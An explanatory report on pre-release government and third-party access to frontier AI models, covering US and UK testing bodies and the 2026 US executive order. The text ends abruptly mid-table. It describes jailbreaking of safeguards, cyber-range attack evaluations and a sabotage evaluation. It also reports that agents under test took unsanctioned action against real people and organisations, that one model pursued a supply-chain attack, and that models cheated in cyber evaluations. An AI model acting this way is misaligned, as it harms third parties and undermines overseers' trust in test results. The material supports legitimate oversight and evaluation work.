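# Government early access to AI models and the choice of outside organisations that share it

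## What early access is and who receives it

Early access is the use of an artificial intelligence model by someone outside its developer before general release. The developer is the company that trains the model and grants access to it; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. The outsiders may be government testers, private testing firms, university laboratories, or companies that want to protect their own networks. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, had begun testing models before release by February 2024, according to its progress report of that month. Its American counterpart signed its first agreements with developers in August 2024. Since June 2026, under Executive Order 14409, the US government has also helped choose which organisations outside government may use certain models early.

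Most of these models are large language models. They produce text and computer code, and they can work as agents, carrying out long chains of steps on a computer without a person directing each one. A model that can find flaws in a program is as useful to a thief as to an engineer who wants to repair them. For that reason, most of the argument about early access is about cybersecurity, and much less of it is about biological and chemical weapons.

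### Why a model goes to outsiders before release

Developers test their own models, but they have a commercial stake in the results and lack some of the knowledge that a good test needs. Weapons laboratories and intelligence agencies know things about pathogens, nuclear material and network attacks that a company cannot put into its own tests. If outside testers with early access find that a model would give real help to an attacker, the developer can still delay the release, add protections or limit who can use the model. It can do much less after release, and almost nothing if it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which anyone can then copy and run).

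Outsiders also test the safeguards that stop a capable model from giving dangerous help. These are training that makes the model refuse and separate filters that check its inputs and outputs. Testers try to get round them, which is called jailbreaking. In February 2026 UK AISI described an automated technique that produces "universal" jailbreaks, which work across many different requests, against the best-defended systems. Testers need the safeguards on, in the form the public will meet, to find out whether they hold, but need them off to measure what the model can do, because refusals hide its abilities.

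Banks, hospitals and software makers receive early access so that they can repair flaws in software. If a new model can find unknown flaws in common software, someone will eventually use it to do so, and it is better for the software's owners to look first. Their head start is short. In mid-2026 UK AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. AISI cautioned that the result did not predict whether open models would match the larger jumps of spring 2026. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that by December Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), was assuming a lag of 4 to 6 months and expected open models as capable as OpenAI's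 newest during 2027.

Receiving a model a few weeks early adds those weeks to the perhaps half a year that defenders have before a comparable open model is released. Attackers who can jailbreak the closed model on the day of its release do not need to wait for an open one, so the head start may be shorter. Haigh advises patching within hours. A few weeks' notice helps a company that can do this a good deal, but it helps very little if the company patches every quarter.

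### The usual order of access

The developer has access to a model first, then the government, then selected organisations, then the public. Each group is larger and harder to control than the one before it, and what people in one group learn can still change the terms of access for the next.

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 shows most of the sequence. OpenAI first tested the model itself and concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it met the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities. Given suitable tools, a model at that level can discover unknown flaws and build working attacks on many well-protected systems without human direction. According to Goryachev's personal site, OpenAI then released Astra to a limited set of organisations, and later to paying ChatGPT users. The public version declines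 advanced offensive work, such as writing code to prove that a flaw is exploitable. OpenAI relaxes these limits in stages for defenders it has vetted, through a programme called Daybreak.

The government gets early access under voluntary agreements, and how long it has access before others do varies by model. Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and UK AISI published test results the same month. On 30 April, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison linked to UK AISI's tests of Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and noted that GPT-5.5, unlike Mythos, was generally available (Willison, 2026). For some weeks, anyone could read UK AISI's findings about Mythos, but few people could use the model.

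### Evaluators, defenders and auditors

An evaluator receives a model to test it and report the findings. For *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a security firm that tests AI systems, compared the model with an older one, GPT-5.6 Sol, on its own set of challenges. Astra succeeded every time in simulated network attacks, compared with 94% for Sol, and every time in finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 85% for Sol. The two were level at evading detection, at 52% and 51%. Irregular concluded that offensive use of Astra could endanger real systems, though the model had not broken into fully hardened targets. To write such a report, a firm needs a set of tasks, an older model for comparison, and enough skill in handling models to tell the model's failures from its own mistakes.

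Defenders receive a model to find and fix weaknesses in systems they run or supply. UK AISI acted as a defender for two weeks in 2026, when its engineering, security and cyber teams used several frontier models to search a staging copy of their own research platform for misconfigurations, which are wrong settings that can leave a system open. AISI reports that the teams found and fixed several real faults. Because the goal of this work is a safer system, defenders do not need to establish whether a rival model would have found more faults or whether the same model would do as well on another network.

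An auditor checks whether a developer keeps to stated rules or commitments. OpenAI's finding on Astra is an example of where this matters. The company's framework calls for stronger safeguards for a model at the Critical level, both during development and before release. An auditor would ask for records showing what those safeguards were, when the company put them in place and who approved the release. Test scores would provide almost none of this information. Outside checks of this kind remain weak. Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, who run Anthropic and OpenAI, have both promoted independent firms to vet their companies' safety practices, but the companies can limit those firms' access and dispense with their evaluations, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

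A large bank makes a good defender because it knows its payment software better than anyone else does, employs people who can patch that software overnight, and loses money if they fail. But it is a poor judge of a model. Its engineers see only how the model performs on the bank's systems, with the instructions they thought to give it. They have no set of tasks that earlier models have also attempted, and no reason to ask about pathogens. If they find nothing, the bank cannot tell whether its systems are sound, the model is weak, or the engineers used it badly.

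A testing firm, by contrast, can measure a model well but has no payment network to repair, so including it among the defenders would achieve little. An auditor needs documents, interviews and independence from the developer, but not the task set or a payment network. An evaluator that had helped design a developer's safeguards would be checking its own work if it became the auditor.

The danger of access differs too. UK AISI runs its tests under permissive conditions, with some safety filters disabled and access to the open internet. On 28 July 2026 its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) disclosed that agents under test had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". In October AISI published a further inquiry into why Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had pursued a supply-chain attack,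 which reaches its victims through software they install. If a specialist institute can lose control of a test, a bank has good reason to ask for the version with the safeguards on.

### CAISI, the American tester

The American testing body has had three names in three years. The Biden administration created it as the U.S. AI Safety Institute after a 2023 executive order and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. In June 2025, under President Trump, the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for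 AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but nearly all of its record dates from before that change, and CAISI is still the name in common use.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's access to models began with two memoranda of understanding, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, these gave the institute access to major new models before and after public release, and the institute planned to advise the companies on safety improvements together with its British counterpart. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) noted that such memoranda are not legally binding. Even so, the American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet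 and OpenAI's o1 before each was deployed, and published their findings in November and December 2024 respectively.

Slides that NIST (2026) showed to its advisory committee in March describe the terms of CAISI's access to models. CAISI gets privileged access before and after deployment, shares its results with the developer in confidence, and may jailbreak the model under a waiver of the terms of service that ordinary customers don't have. The slides also list research and data agreements with outside organisations, including the model testers METR and SecureBio, the think tank RAND, and Carnegie Mellon University. These agreements give CAISI private benchmarks and proprietary data. The slides don't mention any right for the partners to use unreleased models, so being a CAISI partner is not the same as having early access.

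On 5 May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that CAISI had also renegotiated its two older agreements, so all five leading American developers now took part. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* said the agency had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. That figure combines tests done before and after release, so it doesn't show how often CAISI tested a model before release. Developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

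CAISI shares this work with other agencies through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, which it chairs. The taskforce dates from November 2024. Its first members were the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency; and the National Institutes of Health. More than ten agencies had joined by May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Members contribute specialists and equipment, so CAISI, a small office, can draw on a nuclear laboratory's knowledge of nuclear risks. They also develop tests together and carry out joint risk assessments, and CAISI passes the findings to national security agencies.

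The office receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, the Associated Press reported in November 2026. Congress has passed no statute establishing it, so it lacks permanent legal standing. At the time of the report, it had no permanent director, had stopped publishing its research, and was reporting informally to a White House office, according to two former officials. Much of what the government now does with early access is therefore hard to judge from outside. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

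### UK AISI

The British institute also depends on voluntary cooperation, and it publishes far more than its American counterpart. In April 2024 the two agreed to test models jointly and share access to them. The British institute extended its partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and announced one with Microsoft in May 2026, on the same day as CAISI's agreements. The two governments still work together. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is a joint study of a Chinese model, which trailed the leading closed American models on cyber tasks.

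UK AISI also tests models for risks other than weapons and hacking. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models working as coding assistants inside an AI company would sabotage safety research. They tested four models, including a pre-release snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and found no confirmed case of sabotage.

### A published evaluation: Claude Mythos Preview

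*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, is UK AISI's fullest public account of a model not yet on general release. The institute began with capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model has to exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. For the harder tasks, the institute averaged five runs, each using up to 50 million tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. On expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

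Such tasks test one skill at a time, whereas a real intrusion combines dozens of steps. The institute had therefore built "The Last Ones", which The Decoder describes as a simulated company network of four subnets and around 20 hosts. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. It completed the attack in three of them, the first model to do so, and averaged 22 steps per attempt. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which imitates the control systems of industrial machinery. It got stuck in the part of the network made up of ordinary office computers, so the failure is poor evidence about its skill with industrial systems.

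AISI noted that its staff had directed the model to attack and had given it access to the network. The range had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once inside them, but could not say for sure whether it could attack well-defended ones. It also expected better results with a larger token budget, so in that respect the scores are a minimum.

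Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 11% and 60% (95% Wilson interval). A score also doesn't show how the model reached it. In July 2026, UK AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

UK AISI later tested a newer checkpoint (saved state) of the same model, which solved "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten. The rise from three to six on "The Last Ones" could be luck with so few attempts. The success on "Cooling Tower", which no model had solved before, is less likely to be chance. An evaluator who tests only an early version may therefore describe a weaker model than the one customers receive.

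To address the missing defences, the institute used a harder range, "Zero Energy", and published the results in December 2026. Help Net Security reports that this network has endpoint protection, encrypted or signed internal traffic and no planted route for an attack. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took over the network in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Again, no human defenders responded. The institute had also disabled the models' safeguards and, for technical reasons, switched off one important Windows protection. A mistake in the router's settings let the models skip the outer machines they were supposed to capture first.

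Irregular had seen GPT-6 Astra fail against fully hardened targets, while UK AISI saw it take over a hardened network every time. These findings need not conflict, because evaluators have no common definition of "hardened" and the router fault alone made UK AISI's target easier than its designers intended. But officials who read only one of the reports would have formed different ideas of what the model could do, depending on which one they read.

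## The American scheme of 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. An executive order instructs federal agencies, and it can't put new duties on private companies unless an existing law allows it. The Federal Register published the order three days later as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 2 covers the defence of computer networks, and Section 3 covers access to new models for the government and selected outsiders before release. Over the following months, officials restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI, opened a clearinghouse for software flaws, and wrote a framework that they did not publish. Most public knowledge of how outside organisations are chosen comes from journalists' unnamed sources, so it matters whether a claim comes from the order, an official's statement or an anonymous report.

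### Section 3, clause by clause

Section 3 gives the work to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is part of the Department of Homeland Security. They had 60 days, until 1 August, and had to consult several other officials, including the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity, and the director of NIST. The order doesn't mention CAISI, although CAISI already had testing agreements with all five leading American developers. CAISI is involved only as part of NIST.

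Section 3(a) requires the agencies to build a classified process for testing and scoring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Because only cyber capabilities count, a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the definition.

The NSA Director makes the final determination, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. It is not entirely clear whether the Director sets the threshold once, rules on each model, or does both, because "such a determination" follows a clause about the threshold. Section 3(b)(i) suggests rulings on individual models, because it lets a developer ask whether a model still under development meets the designation. The agencies may share their assessments with developers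 and researchers "as appropriate", but this wording does not require them to.

Section 3(b) calls for a voluntary framework that the agencies are to design with developers. A participating developer can give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners". The 30 days count back from that release, not from the public one. The order sets no minimum for this period, so two days would comply, and no minimum for the partners' head start over the public. The word "other" implies that the government is itself a trusted partner, the first to receive the model. In return for access, the government must accept rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure, whose content the order leaves to the framework.

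Under Section 3(b)(iii), developers can work with the government through the framework "to select trusted partners", outside organisations that then receive covered models early. The clause does not name an agency for this task or include a rule for resolving disagreements. If a developer wants to include a foreign bank and officials object, the text does not specify who decides. Since the framework is voluntary, the developer could in principle leave it and choose its own partners.

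Section 3(c) bars anyone from reading Section 3 as authorising "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. It is often described as a ban on licensing, but it doesn't stop officials from using powers they already have under other laws, and Section 5(a) of the order expressly preserves those powers.

### What the order leaves undefined

*Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, points out that the order leaves the definition of a covered frontier model to a later, secret process. It adds that the scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks.

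The order uses the term "trusted partners" twice but does not define it. The Congressional Research Service gave critical infrastructure companies as an example, which is a reasonable interpretation that the text does not confirm. The order sets no admission criteria, limit on numbers, nationality rule or application procedure, and it does not require reasons for a refusal. Under Section 5(c), it creates no rights enforceable in court against the government, so an organisation that was not admitted would have to base any lawsuit on another law.

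The closest thing to a criterion for choosing outside organisations is the stated purpose of early access, which is to "promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure". The second half applies to defenders, such as banks and power companies. The purpose covers evaluators less clearly. A university laboratory that wanted to measure whether a model deceives its users would have to argue that its work counts as secure innovation, and nobody outside the government knows whether it would accept that argument.

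A separate provision on access, Section 2(c)(iii), requires CISA to help agencies, state and local authorities, and operators of critical infrastructure obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". The examples are rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which a developer would not normally think of first. The provision doesn't specify whether they should get the models before or after release, and the order doesn't connect it with the selection of trusted partners. The timing was also awkward, because CISA's directives were due by 2 July, a month before the deadline for the process that would decide which models were covered.

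### The restriction of Mythos 5 and Fable 5

The first government-approved list of users came from export controls, before the framework existed. Claude Fable 5 was a general-purpose model that Anthropic sold to the public, and Mythos 5 was a related model, the company's strongest at cybersecurity. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, Anthropic received a directive under export control rules, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive required the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched them off for all customers.

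Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no details of the government's concern. The company believed that officials had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5, which essentially involved asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed had exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and the company argued that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* traces the government's concern to a report by researchers at Amazon. The description of the flaw as minor comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in describing it that way.

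Anthropic said that the US government, UK AISI and several private organisations had helped test Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total in the weeks before launch, and that none had found a universal jailbreak. Despite this early access, a narrower finding that reached the government after the launch was enough to take the model off the market. The company said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in statute, with clear rules and technical grounds, but that this directive met none of those conditions.

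Mythos 5 came back first. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department, in a letter dated 26 June, allowed Anthropic to restore access for what the company called "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers". GovCon Wire described them as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Quartz put their number at roughly 100, but this figure may be unreliable because the same article said Fable 5 was still restricted in mid-July, when it had been back on sale for more than two weeks.

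The department lifted the export controls on both models on 30 June, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. ICTbusiness' *US Lifts Export Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 AI Models* reported that Mythos 5 stayed limited to the organisations approved under the controls while Anthropic worked with the government to widen the group. Axios reported in *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) that the department kept the power to withdraw access again and that the administration was keeping the most powerful models from allied countries. Before the restrictions, Anthropic had planned to offer Mythos to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries through Project Glasswing, its own programme for defenders, and that programme continued.

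Some observers saw the episode as a plain breach of the June order. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) argued that the administration had disclaimed a licensing regime and then moved to create one. This fairly describes the effect on Anthropic, which could not sell its product until officials agreed. It is weaker as a reading of the order, because Section 3(c) restricts only what officials may derive from Section 3, and the directive was based on export controls. A developer that relies on the word "voluntary" in the order therefore has less protection than it may think.

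### The limits on GPT-5.6

On 24 June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company would first release its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to, according to two people who spoke to The Information. The government made this request without a legal order. The next day, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Axios, relying on one unnamed source, called it the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch; the government had intervened over Fable 5 after that model's launch.

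Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched the model on 26 June to around 20 companies. Accounts differ on how much say the government had in choosing them. OpenAI wrote publicly that it was starting with trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean only that it sent officials a list. But in a memo to employees, described by Quartz (2026), Altman said that the government was approving access customer by customer. If the memo is accurate, officials could veto a company, and the public statement understated their role. The memo is stronger evidence than an anonymous remark because Altman dealt with the government himself, but the public knows of it only through the press.

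Nobody outside the government and OpenAI learned why particular companies were given access. The framework and the benchmark for identifying covered models were both still more than a month from their deadlines. On a help page, OpenAI said only that the preview was open to a small group of trusted partners and organisations with an OpenAI account representative. A company with an account representative is already a substantial customer, so this is a commercial qualification that has little to do with whether the company runs a hospital network or a power grid.

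The restriction was short. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly. OpenAI had complied with the restriction, but it wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users and developers. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argued that the clearance made government approval of releases a formal practice, and that OpenAI had agreed to the request after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. The dates fit this explanation, since the request became public 13 days after the directive to Anthropic. According to one of The Information's sources, Altman had told his staff that a staged release was the best way to get the model to everyone soon, and OpenAI may have acted for both reasons.

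### Gold Eagle

On 14 July the administration launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. Companies and government agencies were starting to use AI to search for flaws, and without coordination they would scan the same software repeatedly and overwhelm its maintainers with duplicate reports. The White House (2026) said Gold Eagle had begun to collect vulnerabilities from across industries, rank them by priority and coordinate checks on them. The Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department run it with industry partners.

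Gold Eagle collects vulnerability reports generated by AI and passes selected ones to VINCE, an older platform where researchers and software makers can discuss a flaw before it becomes public, according to a law firm's analysis in the National Law Review. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University runs VINCE. The institute is a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), a research organisation that a government agency sponsors and that may take only limited outside work. It generally may not compete with private companies, so companies have less reason to fear that their secrets will reach a rival. The analysis also identified two unresolved issues. The administration had issued no guidance on how companies could join Gold Eagle or how it would protect what they submitted. In addition, the Treasury leads Gold Eagle but the Defense Department sponsors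 the institute, and an FFRDC may work for agencies other than its sponsor only under limited conditions. The Treasury had also not specifically asked Congress for 2027 funding for a clearinghouse, according to the Congressional Research Service.

None of these tasks involves deciding who receives a new model. Three days after the launch, however, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (CNBC, 2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration had begun to decide which companies could use the newest models. It cited one person for each of two more specific claims: that future releases would need explicit government approval of the partners involved, and that Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of approving them. The article said that this left the future of Glasswing and of OpenAI's Daybreak in doubt.

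A White House official denied the claim to CNBC, saying that the government does not approve AI releases by private companies and that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies". Other outlets then repeated the story. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* treated government approval of partner lists as settled and concluded that the government had gained control over distribution without legislation. Quartz ran a similar account. Both relied on CNBC for the claim, so neither is independent evidence for it.

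The claim that Gold Eagle selects partners has little support. Gold Eagle carries out Section 2(d) of the order, which covers scanning for vulnerabilities, confirming them, and coordinating repairs and patches. The power to help select trusted partners is in Section 3(b)(iii), and the National Law Review analysis, written after the launch, treats the Section 3 process as separate and unchanged. Still, the text doesn't rule the claim out. The Treasury, NSA and CISA work on both sections and could ask the same staff to do both jobs. A clearinghouse would also learn which companies repair their flaws quickly, which would help in choosing defenders. A source who heard officials discuss the two projects in one meeting might have confused the two, or might have known of a plan that the administration never announced.

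CNBC's broader claim, that officials had a say over who received new models, is much better supported. Anthropic acknowledged an "approved set of providers" for Mythos 5, and Altman's memo describes approvals for GPT-5.6. The denial is also hard to reconcile with an earlier post on X by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wrote when the export controls ended that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". The White House could answer that Fable 5 needed approval only because it was under export controls, but that would not explain why OpenAI, which was under no such controls, sent the government its list of partners.

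### The unpublished framework

The agencies appear to have met the 1 August deadline. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that a White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final and that industry representatives would discuss it at the White House the next day. The official said nothing about its contents. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* cites three unnamed sources who said the administration did not plan to publish the framework and would give the details only to companies taking part. The order requires secrecy for the benchmark but does not address whether the framework should be published.

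Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*, citing Politico, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had reviewed a draft of the framework and sent joint comments. They asked that developers remain free to run A/B tests, in which different users receive different versions of a model, without government interference, and the White House agreed. The order required the agencies to design the framework with developers. It didn't require them to consult the banks, hospitals and laboratories that might want to become trusted partners, and no report shows that the agencies did so.

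Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* gives the fullest description of the document, based on several unnamed people briefed on the August meetings. The table compares their description with the order.

| Matter | Text of the order | Framework, as sources described it to Axios |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Models above a threshold for cyber capabilities; no distinction between open and closed models | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, with no clear definition of either; open models excluded |
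| Government's window | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | A 30-day review before release; officials encouraged companies to send versions close to the public one |
| Handling of the model | Rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure, without details | Storage in high-security environments, limits on employees' access, detailed logs of who uses the model |
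| Reviewers | NSA Director makes the determination, after consulting other officials | Various officials, not a single office or agency |
| Trusted partners | Developers and the government select them together | Unclear, including whether foreign governments qualify |

If Axios' sources were right, the framework defines a covered model differently from the order. A threshold for cyber capabilities can stay fixed as models improve, so more of them cross it. "State-of-the-art" moves with the best model of the day, so a model covered in August could drop out by the following spring because rivals had overtaken it, despite being no less dangerous. The framework may combine the two tests, but people outside the process can't check.

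The handling rules address a real danger. The Congressional Research Service had warned in July that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems would make those systems a target. Secure storage makes theft harder, and logs help investigators identify who was responsible if a model leaks. But the rules, as reported, apply to the government's own review. Axios' sources described no equivalent for trusted partners, who would receive the same model soon afterwards. There would be more of these partners, and their security would probably be weaker than NSA's.

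Testing nearly finished models, as requested under the scheme, avoids the problem UK AISI had with Mythos Preview, where a later checkpoint scored higher than the one first tested. But it leaves developers less time to make changes before launch.

Officials were still settling what NIST and CISA would do in the evaluations even after the framework was final, according to Campus Technology. In a letter of 3 August, five Democratic senators asked the administration which agencies would decide whether a model was a security risk, whether independent experts would take part, and how a developer could appeal. They requested an unclassified answer within 30 days. By September a coalition of left- and right-wing groups was calling for the framework's release, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026).

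### Trusted-partner selection since September

In September The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* said membership of the trusted-partner programme might be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America" and reported that people outside the administration could not tell how it worked. A member would get a head start on repairs and could begin building products on the model before its competitors. Without published criteria, a company could not know whether to present itself as a defender of critical infrastructure, an important customer of the developer, or something else.

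On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a new task force on AI policy, the "Super Intelligence Force", which might have taken charge of the scheme. It would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, critical infrastructure providers and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* noted that Trump's announcement gave no indication of the group's authority.

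Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* summarised press reports of the group's charter. Clayton chairs the group. His vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, who oversees research and engineering at the Defense Department, and Scott Kupor, the head of the government's personnel office. The task force has 120 days to report to Trump on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the danger of excessive regulation. It is also to consider whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards. The summary doesn't mention trusted partners. The standards could eventually affect which models go through early access, but they would not decide who receives those models. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the initiative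 lacked a lasting strategy with authority from Congress.

The only reported change in access that autumn concerned UK AISI, a foreign evaluator. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026), a Reuters report of 12 October, relays a Telegraph story that the administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI unreleased models, and then reversed that decision. Spokespeople for Trump and the two companies did not immediately respond to Reuters, so the Telegraph is the only source for this account. If it is correct, the administration was influencing which allied governments could test American models as well as which companies could use them. The order contains no provision on foreign testers, and the administration published no rule with either the request or its reversal.

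On 3 December, members of the task force met companies that had signed a voluntary safety accord with the White House. The official statement, as reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), set dates for hiring auditors and putting internal controls in place. It did not mention the choice of trusted partners.

By early December 2026 the administration had not published criteria for trusted partners, a list of them or the name of an official responsible for choosing them. Its record also doesn't show a single agency making the choice. The Commerce Department approved the users of Mythos 5, two White House offices dealt with OpenAI over GPT-5.6, and CNBC's source pointed to a Treasury-led clearinghouse. A hospital group that wanted early access to the next model would not know which of these to contact, and might do better to ask the developer.

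## Deciding what access is for, how deep it goes and how many receive it

Before an agency can choose trusted partners, it has to decide what they will do with the model. The stated purpose of Executive Order 14409, secure innovation and stronger cybersecurity for critical infrastructure, is too broad to settle this. An agency could set a narrower goal, such as having hospitals repair flaws in their patient-record software before a new model goes on sale. It would then give the companies that write the software and a few large hospital groups a model that does not refuse to search for flaws. If the agency wants to know whether the model could break into a hospital's computer systems without human help, one or two testing firms are enough, and they need a version without safeguards.

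The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers outside assessment especially valuable for models near a dangerous threshold and in specialised or classified fields. A leak would also do the most harm in these cases, so an agency can't simply ask for everyone to get the deepest access.

### What an evaluator can learn at each depth

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three depths of access to a model. With black-box access, an evaluator sends requests and reads the answers. The developer may also show the model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before it answers, and supply a "helpful-only" version that never went through safety training. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings and lets the evaluator fine-tune the model, which means training it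 further on the evaluator's own data. With white-box access, the evaluator can read and change the model's internal state while it runs.

A developer can give an evaluator even white-box access without handing over the weights, either through an interface that keeps them on the developer's servers or by having the evaluator work at the developer's offices. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model indefinitely without its safeguards, so a selecting agency should support a transfer only for a very good reason.

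An evaluator limited to ordinary queries with the safeguards on can't always tell whether a model lacked a skill or held back. Access to the helpful-only version and the chain of thought helps to tell these apart. Evaluators also need tools and long running times, because a model working as an agent can do things in ten hours that it can't do in one reply. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots.

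Rare behaviour is hard to find by prompting a model. If a model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator who asks 1,000 times has only about a 10% chance of seeing it. Grey-box access can include log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each token. An evaluator can use these to calculate the chance of a particular answer without having to see it. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that safety training has hidden. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. An evaluator is unlikely to find the trigger by chance, so white-box methods are better suited to detecting backdoors.

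Outside evaluators can also use documents from the developer. A description of the developer's own tests helps them find the gaps, and a list of dangerous topics in the training data helps them decide what to look for. A developer that won't share its results can offer an attestation, a formal statement that something is true. OpenAI once gave METR, the nonprofit model tester, an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. An attestation is easy for a developer to give, but the evaluator has no way to check it.

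Charnock and colleagues combine the depth of access with the amount of information to form three access levels.

| Level | What the evaluator receives | What the evaluator can conclude |
|---|---|---|
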